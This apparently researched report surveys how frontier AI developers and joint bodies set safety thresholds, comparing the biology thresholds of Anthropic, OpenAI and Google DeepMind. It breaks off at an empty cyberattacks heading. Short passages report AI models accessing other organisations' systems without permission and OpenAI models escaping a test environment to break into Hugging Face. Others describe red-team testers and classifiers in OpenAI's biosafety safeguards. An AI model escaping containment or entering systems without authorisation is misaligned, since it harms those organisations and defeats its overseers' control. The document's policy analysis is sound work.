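# How groups of frontier AI developers set shared safety thresholds, and how members' differing attitudes to risk affect them

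## Safety thresholds and the groups that try to share them

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The frontier moves as models improve. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples of frontier systems, and newer models have since overtaken all three. Since late 2023, more than a dozen developers have published safety frameworks, which state which dangerous abilities a company will test its models for and what it will do when it finds one. The point at which it must act is a threshold. Each company wrote its early frameworks alone, for its own models. Developers have since tried to share some thresholds through industry bodies and joint pledges, which is harder because they compete with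 one another and differ in how much they worry about catastrophe.

Frameworks deal with only a small part of what can go wrong with AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys the policies of the Forum's members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members were beginning to agree on a few dangers. A model might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or help them attack critical infrastructure through computer networks. It might also act autonomously in dangerous ways, either by fully automating AI research, so that progress outruns oversight, or by pursuing aims its developers never gave it. Every member covered at least two of these areas. The Forum distinguishes them from other AI harms because the model adds something a search engine does not, it could plausibly lead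 to mass harm, and the harm could come too fast to stop or be impossible to undo.

Developers agree less on how large a harm must be to count. The Forum refers to severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, and notes that developers have no standard figure. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets the minimum at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

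A framework consists mostly of if-then rules. If tests show that a model has a certain ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before releasing the model or, for the most dangerous abilities, before training it further. Safeguards include restricting who may use the model, monitoring for misuse, and preventing theft of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), since anyone who steals them can run the model. The company must then judge whether the risk that remains with the safeguards working is low enough to go ahead. Deciding in advance which abilities require safeguards is meant to keep a company from spending on safeguards years too early, or putting them off once a dangerous model exists and customers are waiting for it.

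### Four types of threshold

Developers and regulators state thresholds in different units, and the choice of unit decides what a company has to measure.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Anyone with the training records can check the figure, and a developer can forecast it before training starts. But training compute is a poor guide to danger, since a small model may have a harmful skill that a much larger one lacks. Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

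A capability threshold is an ability that would make a model too dangerous without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of providing clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

An outcome threshold starts with a result the developer regards as intolerable and a set of scenarios in which someone misuses a model to cause it. Meta took this approach in February 2025. Its testers might start with the development of a biological weapon, list the ways an attacker could develop one, and ask whether the model enables a way that existing tools do not. The answer can depend on how Meta plans to release the model, because people can do more with weights that anyone can download than with a service they use through a monitored interface.

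A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. In US civil aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, used the term "risk thresholds" differently, for limits that described abilities. Under the definition above, those are capability thresholds.

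Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are the most principled of the four because harm is what everyone cares about and the other three only measure proxies for it. Risk thresholds also let a company hold biological and cyber risks to the same expected number of deaths, whereas capability thresholds drawn up separately may tolerate very different amounts of danger without anyone noticing. A company that has written down its limit beforehand will also find it harder to persuade itself afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

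Nobody can estimate the risks well. There are few past accidents to count, and the relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which know who might want to misuse them. A numerical limit also rewards companies for producing low estimates. Limits in older industries vary too widely to offer much guidance on where to set one for AI. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues cite range from one in a million per year to one in a hundred billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

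Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise. The company first defines a risk threshold. It then builds risk models, which trace how a model's abilities could lead to actual harm, and uses them to find the level of ability at which risk would exceed the risk threshold without safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on in day-to-day decisions. They say risk thresholds should inform the capability threshold but not determine it, at least until risk estimates improve. They also say regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, but companies should start experimenting without waiting for them.

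Most developers have set capability thresholds without first setting risk thresholds. In its February 2025 brief, the Frontier Model Forum reports that capability thresholds are the most common kind because they track danger more closely than compute does, and because developers can measure abilities more easily than they can estimate risk. Those are fair reasons, but a capability threshold alone makes companies harder to compare because it doesn't show how much danger a developer is willing to accept. Two developers could adopt the same threshold for helping novices make pathogens, one because it considers a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster intolerable and the other because it would accept one in ten. The difference would only emerge later, when they had to decide how good the safeguards must be.

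### One threshold from test to safeguard

OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry shows how much judgement it takes to act on a written threshold. A model reaches this level when it gives "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat. The help must exceed what the tools available in 2021 offered. OpenAI must have strong security controls and safeguards against misuse before it releases such a model outside the company.

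No test measures that directly, since OpenAI cannot ask novices to make weapons. Instead, it runs automated tests of related skills and decides beforehand what score on each would suggest that the model may have crossed the threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, which weighs them with any other evidence and can ask for deeper studies. The group then makes a determination, a formal judgement of whether the model has reached the threshold, and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

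In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs programs on a user's behalf. According to Fortune (2025), it was the first product that OpenAI had classed as High for biological risk. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed test results. OpenAI ran most of the tests on versions of the model without the usual training to refuse, to see the full extent of what it could do. On 108 questions about mistakes in laboratory protocols, it scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model but lower than the median expert, who got 42% right. On questions about practical knowledge that is rarely published, it beat the 80th percentile of PhD-level experts but fell short of the experts' consensus answers. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, asked it ten very hard questions that required a thorough literature search. It answered four, against an average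 of 1.5 for its predecessor, o3. Seven invited experts thought it could greatly speed up the work of people who already had laboratory experience. They said that inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and that some of the model's errors could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

OpenAI concluded that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High as a precaution. Its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and a series of small improvements could together push a model over it, even if none was alarming alone. Another company with the same scores and the same written threshold could have decided the other way without breaking its own rules.

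OpenAI put safeguards in place because of this determination. It trained the model to refuse all help with weaponisation and to withhold detailed, actionable advice on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. A fast classifier also checks all traffic for biological content and passes any it finds to a second, slower model, which determines whether the user sees the answer. On deliberately difficult examples, the second model caught about 84% of the dangerous material, but it also blocked a good deal of harmless material. OpenAI also bans accounts that seek dangerous material and pays selected outside researchers to find ways around the safeguards.

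Before release, 16 testers with relevant doctorates tried to break the protections and made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI says it fixed each of these or found on review that the content was allowed. In another trial, people without a background in biosafety took quizzes about making biological agents, with and without the product. Their average score rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one agent and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. These results are only slightly reassuring, because OpenAI had designed the trial to detect only a large effect. The participants were also using the protected product, so the trial provides little evidence about what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

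OpenAI made the same precautionary choice for GPT-5's reasoning model soon afterwards. The level above High is "Critical", at which OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of 1 September 2026, announced the first model it had placed at that level, for cybersecurity. OpenAI was already revising the rules by then, as Constantin (2026) had reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But the April 2025 version was still in use in late October, when, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI put a second, much cheaper model at the Critical level and released it to paying users.

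### Kinds of industry body

This testing and delay cost money, and a developer that holds to a strict threshold alone may lose customers to rivals with weaker safeguards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave this reason when it called for common standards in November 2026, citing the cost of its own pause in training that September. A rival's accident could also harm the public and damage the reputation of every other developer, however careful.

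Companies that want to share a safety threshold can organise in several ways, which differ mainly in what happens to a member that ignores the rules.

A consortium is a standing organisation with members, a governing board and a programme of work. The main one in this field is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. On its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page, the Forum describes its task as drawing on its members' expertise to develop best practices and guidance. A typical publication is its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), which describes an emerging consensus on a core threshold for biology. Members can choose whether to follow such guidance.

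A signed pledge needs no organisation, because the companies that sign it, often alongside governments, carry it out themselves. At the Seoul summit of 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. In November 2026 ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, joined Canada and five other countries in the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which includes a promise to develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta had not signed, and that it was not yet clear how the commitments would be enforced. The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which the White House and several developers released in the autumn of 2026, is also voluntary, although Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees it as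 a path towards self-regulation.

A standards body writes specifications precise enough for an outsider to check, covering how to run a test, what to report after an incident, and what an auditor must know. It cannot by itself make companies follow them, though a government or a large customer may require compliance.

A self-regulatory organisation is a private body, usually funded by the industry, that makes rules for its members, inspects them and can discipline those that fall short. The usual American example is FINRA, which oversees brokers and investment firms. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion article, recommends the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations as a model. American nuclear companies set it up in December 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island had turned the public against all of them. The article describes AI companies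 as "hostages of one another" in the same way, but concedes that nuclear material is easier to count than algorithms.

The body that developers are now planning has features of both of the last two kinds. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working on it with Anthropic and Google. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes it as a self-regulatory body modelled on the brokers' regulator. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports the same model and gives the proposed name. The fullest list of its intended duties is in 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. These duties look more like those of a standards body: supporting outside testing before release, setting rules for reporting incidents, advising companies on how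 to carry out promises they have already made, and accrediting auditors. The planners had not yet decided who could join, or whether the authority would test models itself.

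## What developers have agreed so far

By early December 2026, frontier developers had made joint safety promises in Seoul, at the White House and in Paris, and several had worked together for years in the Frontier Model Forum. None of these agreements sets the same binding threshold for every member. Most commit companies to similar steps but let each one decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Four degrees of agreement

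Developers share a vocabulary when they mean the same things by the same terms. Two companies might agree, for instance, on who counts as a novice and what counts as meaningful help in making a known pathogen. Outsiders can then compare their frameworks more easily, but each company may still set its own threshold.

A shared procedure is a set of steps that every member promises to take, such as testing models before release or hiring an outside auditor. Companies can follow the same steps and still reach different decisions. For example, another developer might have reached a different decision than OpenAI did from ChatGPT agent's test scores.

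A common floor is a minimum standard that every member must meet. For example, members might agree not to offer the public a model that can help novices make pathogens unless its safeguards withstand a set amount of attack by experts. Any member could hold itself to a stricter standard, or apply the safeguards to weaker models, but none could do less than the group had agreed.

A shared limit is a level of capability that all members agree not to pass until some condition is met. For example, they might agree not to build a system that can do AI research without human help until outside evaluators confirm that its developer can control it. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for limits on superintelligence would lead to such an agreement if rivals accepted it.

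An agreement contains a common threshold only if it states the same level for every company. This doesn't depend on enforcement. Companies could sign a common limit with no penalty for exceeding it, and a regulator could fine companies for skipping a step in a procedure that lets each company set its own thresholds.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum has worked mainly on vocabulary. Its four founding companies announced it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The founders opened membership to companies that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to making them safe and are willing to contribute to joint work. They did not require applicants to adopt a particular threshold, and no developer had published a safety framework at that time. The Forum is a non-profit with an operating board of members' representatives, so any stricter standard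 it wrote would constrain the companies that direct it.

The Frontier Model Forum lists three tasks on its website: identifying best practices and supporting standards, advancing research, and helping industry, government, academia and civil society exchange information. Thresholds fall under the first task. The Forum wants its members to have a shared understanding of thresholds, the threats they guard against, the tests that detect dangerous abilities, and the safeguards that follow.

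The Frontier Model Forum's workstreams bring together specialists from member companies to compare how they handle a problem, such as testing a model for biological risk. The Forum then writes up what they have in common, with early views in short issue briefs and more detail on companies' practice in longer technical reports. In 2025 it began a series of these reports on how developers carry out their frameworks, starting with capability tests and going on to thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment. The Forum said in its introduction to the series that developers increasingly agreed on the general structure of a framework, but that "significant variation" remained in how they put one into practice. It hoped that more uniform practice would let outsiders compare different companies' assurances.

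This method is good at recording existing agreement. If one member would accept a much higher risk than the others, a report can note the difference, but no member has to change its position. The Forum's 2025 brief on biology is the closest it has come to a shared minimum. The brief includes a core threshold that members were beginning to recognise, but no member has to adopt it.

The members strengthened their commitments slightly in March 2025, when they signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in frontier models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and new capabilities that could cause serious harm. Under this shared procedure, a developer that finds its model doing something dangerous can warn the others, who may then test for the same ability sooner than they otherwise would have. Each developer still decides what the warning means for its own models.

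### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, cover many companies outside the Forum. The signatories included the six companies that were Forum members in 2025, as well as xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, China's Zhipu AI and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

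Under the commitments, each company must set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". It must check whether a model has passed a threshold and how close it is to doing so, and say in advance what it will do if a model passes one. If no safeguard can bring the risk back below the threshold, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

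The Seoul commitments set out a shared procedure for choosing thresholds but leave the thresholds themselves to each company. In the final promise, all 16 companies undertook to stop at intolerable risk, as each defines it. A company may define its threshold by a model's capabilities, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people will use the model. It should take advice from trusted outsiders, including its own government where appropriate, explain how it chose the threshold, and give examples of situations that would cross it. A company that considered a one-in-ten chance of disaster worth taking could write that down, give its reasons and still keep every promise.

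The procedure has had some effect, because a company that follows it has to admit publicly that it would stop at some level of risk, and others can then dispute where it has set that level. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum listed 12 developers that had published frameworks, including ten of the original 16 signatories. The six missing signatories included Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu AI, although the agreed deadline, the Paris summit, had already passed. The signatories had therefore not acted uniformly by that date even on the promise to publish a framework, which is much easier to keep than a promise to stop.

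### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the president's new term for AI in general.) The text fits on one page and, as Infosecurity Magazine explains, consists mainly of four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
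2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it reveals.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

The accord sets out a fairly detailed shared procedure but no shared safety threshold. As worded in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it has an outside auditor assess whether controls are "operating as intended". Each company decides what its controls are intended to do. One company could restrict a model as soon as it can help a trained chemist make a weapon, another could wait until it can help a complete beginner, and both could pass their audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories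 did not choose a common auditor or testing method, but agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

One clause is closer to a uniform standard. All six signatories are to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". They had good reason to include this clause, since Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. But the signatories did not agree on what a company must do after such a breach, or how likely a breach must be before the company holds a model back. The clause is therefore little help in deciding whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

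The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as a change of direction, because in June the president had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their release. The signatories accepted that turning the four layers into law might eventually make sense.

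Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and set deadlines for some of the steps (CNA, 2026, citing a White House statement). By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, possibly a month after hiring the auditors, they are to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance.

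The phrase "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in the White House statement leaves unclear whether the companies will write one standard together or one each. A joint standard would set a minimum for how closely each developer must watch its models, but the companies could write it without agreeing that any particular capability requires safeguards.

### The Paris call

Six weeks after the accord, President Macron of France gathered about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers for a meeting that ended with the Paris call for AI safety and security. The French presidency described the call as the first declaration to unite companies' commitments behind a coordinated international response, although the signatories say it builds on the Seoul commitments.

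Reports differ on how many companies signed, partly because governments published lists while the declaration was still open to new names. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six countries, ten companies and four civil-society groups, and notes that the statement "is being updated". The Dutch list, published the next morning in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, making nine countries. It omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, leaving nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Neither government explains the difference. The figure of seven in some reports seems to come from attendance, since ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas*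 (2026) reports that executives of seven companies joined the meeting, some by video.

The texts also differ slightly on verification. The Dutch version and the host's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include it among the matters that urgently need results. The Canadian version mentions transparency, incident reporting and risk management at the same point but omits verification. The difference matters for thresholds because companies cannot rely on one another's promises without some way to check them.

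All versions of the declaration commit governments, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards. They will publish their evaluation results, except for sensitive findings, in a standard format in a public repository. This would let outsiders compare models much more easily than they can from each company's own reports, and would give the signatories a shared vocabulary and part of a shared procedure. The signatories have not yet written the framework, and the declaration contains no capability or risk thresholds.

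Two of the promises could support a stronger agreement. The signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, so each company would have to meet whatever minimum its authority chose. But companies in different countries might face different minimums unless their governments coordinated. The signatories also promise to have ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. A common limit would also need a level of danger at which to shut a model down, which the signatories did not specify.

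Several other promises are loose. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements. They acknowledge the danger that people will strip the safeguards from models with downloadable weights, but they do not say which abilities would make it wrong to publish the weights. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak.

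Even a well-drafted minimum standard would cover only the companies that accepted it. The table shows which of the main developers have joined each agreement. It uses the Forum's 2025 membership and governments' lists of the Paris signatories from 9 and 10 November 2026.

| Developer | Frontier Model Forum | Seoul commitments | White House Accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
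| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies in all four. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer of models with downloadable weights, is in none of them. BetaKit notes that the American and Chinese governments also did not join the Paris call.

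### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI could produce more exact rules than any of these agreements, because its planners want a permanent organisation that writes standards. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 proposed an American organisation to examine the most capable models before developers release them. According to The Straits Times, he wrote that industry would probably have to provide most of the money, since the organisation would need first-rate technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale testing.

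Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began working-group meetings that same month, as etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) reports. The Information made the talks public in September in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The talks had begun before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

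The three companies originally wanted a body under federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order to set one up, but the order stalled. Stan reports that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. 李 attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and adds that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he would welcome consistent federal requirements, but that the leading developers had to create a standards body even without Washington's support. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that by late September the companies planned a body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early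 in 2027.

The authority is best treated as a plan until one of the three companies announces a launch. At least one news aggregator has reported a formal launch, but OpenAI's statement of 15 September and The Information's reporting describe only preparations. In September the working group was still discussing who might run the authority. 李 names Condoleezza Rice, the former US secretary of state, among the possible leaders, and Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, as a possible scientific adviser. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

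The planners had left open whether the authority would test models itself. If it does, it may overlap with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, which already does some of this testing. Some people in the working group doubted that the centre had the resources for increasingly complicated tests and wanted to give it more, but they had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work. If the authority only accredited auditors, two of them might judge similar results differently, so a shared threshold could be applied more consistently if the authority ran the tests itself.

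The authority would have to decide which models count as frontier models. The planners do not expect to include Meta or the many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations, but could bring them in if their models became capable enough. The authority would write the standards and benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation. These would amount to a shared capability threshold for all the developers it covered, but a model that crossed it would only have to undergo tests. The companies have not said whether the authority would also decide what a developer must do when a model does badly in the tests, and Stan notes that its enforcement powers are undefined.

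The authority's planned duties also include helping developers carry out promises they have already made, which might affect thresholds more. All three companies promised in Seoul not to go ahead with a model whose risk was intolerable. The authority could specify what that means for biological weapons, for example by naming an ability and the safeguards that a model with that ability needs. Members would then share a minimum standard as well as a procedure, which is all they share now. The reports do not show that the authority's planners have agreed to this.

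Some developers distrust the plan because of who is making it. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies deciding who writes them. 李 reports that others worry that the authority's standards will become a barrier to entry and that developers of open models will have little say in rules that may later apply to them. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted the value of another organisation, since companies and policymakers sometimes create one to answer public concern without solving the underlying problem. The Forum's history gives this doubt some support, because the Forum has helped developers describe thresholds in similar terms but has not set one that they all must follow.

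### The Open Secure AI Alliance

A second, much larger group formed the same summer without Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. The Open Secure AI Alliance launched on 27 July 2026 with about two dozen members, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By 4 August it had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Many members, such as Visa and BlackRock, use AI but do not train frontier models. The alliance overlaps with the Frontier Model Forum because Microsoft and Amazon, both Forum members, have contributed software to it.

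In August the alliance proposed guidelines called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, published the text for comment. Under the proposal, an organisation could report in confidence that an AI agent (a system that takes actions on a computer by itself) had caused a security incident, misbehaved or nearly caused harm. The alliance would study the report, notify anyone affected and look for failures that recurred among its members. It would base its recommendations on that evidence.

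SAFE is a shared procedure for learning from incidents. As SiliconANGLE describes it, the proposal sets no level of capability or risk at which a developer must add safeguards or hold back a model. Its findings could still help developers choose such a threshold. If agents from several companies kept getting past the same safeguard, developers would have reason to doubt any threshold that assumed the safeguard worked. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic build many of the most capable agents, so unless they contribute reports too, SAFE will lack much of the evidence most relevant to frontier thresholds.

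## How far members' own thresholds match

The Seoul commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, and many of the companies chose similar words. Two companies can use the same words and still treat the same model differently. Their thresholds match in practice only if both would reach the same judgement about that model and then take similar precautions. For that, they need to agree on five things:

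- the harm, such as making a known pathogen or inventing a new one
- the actor who gets the model's help, such as a novice or a trained biologist
- the baseline, meaning the tools the company compares the model with
- the test, or the evidence the company accepts that a model has crossed the threshold
- the consequence, or what the company must then do

It is easier to compare whether companies have thresholds at all. In 2025 METR looked for common elements in twelve published safety policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, and rules on how often to test, each in nine policies, and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve had some way of holding the company accountable. These counts don't show how strict the policies are, and METR cautioned that each policy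 "reflects a distinct approach to AI risk management."

The frameworks also keep changing. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union, but OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

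### Three developers compared

Anthropic's thresholds in the table below come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July. For Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the biology wording comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety thresholds, and the cyber wording comes from Anterola and colleagues, who used Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025.

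| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower level | "Significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | "Significantly assist a low-resourced actor", making a mass-casualty event substantially easier to cause | High: give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats |
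| Biology, higher level | Replace the "scarce human expertise" needed to develop novel weapons | None in the Forum's list | Critical: enable an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or make a regulated or novel threat without human help |
| Cyber, lower level | None | "Sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale | High: remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" |
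| Cyber, higher level | None | None | Critical: find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks given only a goal |
| Automated AI research | Replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or "double the rate of progress" | A threshold that a measure of the rate of AI progress could cover | A threshold that a measure of the rate of AI progress could cover |

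The entries for Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the last row rely on Anterola and colleagues' judgement that a single threshold based on the rate of AI progress would cover all three companies' wording.

### Biology

The lower biology thresholds are the most alike. The Forum found that all six of its members had a version of the same threshold, which covers models that can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, make or use biological weapons, compared with other resources. Every member described the help as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". None of these words has an agreed definition, and the Forum acknowledged that developers must still judge how much help is too much.

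A model that could coach a novice through growing a known pathogen, but could not help spread it, would cross OpenAI's High threshold, which covers help in creating a threat. Read literally, Anthropic's threshold would not be crossed, because since the 2026 rewrite it has referred to people who "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon. The same model would have crossed Anthropic's 2025 threshold, which said "obtaining, producing, or deploying". Google DeepMind would have to decide how much the model added to someone's ability to cause mass casualties. Anthropic may not intend the change from "or" to "and" to matter, but an outside auditor would have to ask the company.

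The companies also define the attacker differently. OpenAI and Anthropic do so by skill, and both mean someone with a basic technical education. Google DeepMind refers to a "low-resourced actor", which could include an experienced biologist working alone with little money. Anthropic's 2025 threshold was based on almost the opposite, an attacker with no specialist knowledge but with funding and up to a year to work.

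Members considering the same harm and the same actor can still reach different results if they measure a model against different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Amazon and Meta, in the texts the Forum compared, used tools that are publicly available now. Suppose a free model already gives novices good laboratory advice and a new model's advice is slightly better. The new model adds little compared with today's tools but a great deal compared with those of 2021. The Forum warns that a moving baseline can hide dangerous increases in what models can do, because each new model may be only a little better than the last. It also thinks a fixed year may become too inflexible as the world changes, and it leaves the choice open.

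Anthropic used to define its lower threshold against a fixed baseline, the online resources available in 2023. The current wording of that threshold has no baseline. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives an example baseline in a footnote, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Companies have also found their own thresholds hard to apply. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* quotes Anthropic as finding its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, and AI News' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports* reports that the company saw growing uncertainty in measuring them, particularly in biology. In its current policy, Anthropic says it cannot specify in much detail beforehand which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It instead asks developers to make a strong argument that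 their systems are safe, and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. The Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence but says it is unclear which combination is enough.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's higher thresholds both cover new weapons, but under different conditions. Anthropic's applies to a model that could replace one of a few hundred leading specialists whom a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs would otherwise have to recruit. The model must be able to fill that role from design to dissemination, for a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, but it also covers one that, connected to laboratory equipment, can complete the full production of a regulated pathogen by itself. A model that could produce only known pathogens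 by itself would therefore be Critical at OpenAI without meeting Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

Microsoft, Meta and Amazon vary the wording further. Under Microsoft's 2025 framework, a model counts as High if it meaningfully helps someone with a STEM education make and deliver a known weapon, much as at OpenAI. It counts as Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person, whereas OpenAI keeps that label for much more advanced abilities. Meta asks whether small groups with low or moderate skills could succeed at complex chemical and biological work. Amazon's threshold requires that a non-expert could "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, so a model that gave useful but error-prone advice might not cross it. The Forum's list leaves out xAI because it was not a member.

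Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards are more alike than the wording of their thresholds. For models that reach its lower biology threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain automated classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, and payments to outsiders who find ways around the protections. OpenAI used much the same measures for ChatGPT agent. The two companies could therefore agree more easily on minimum safeguards for such models than on the exact ability that should require them.

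### Cyberattacks

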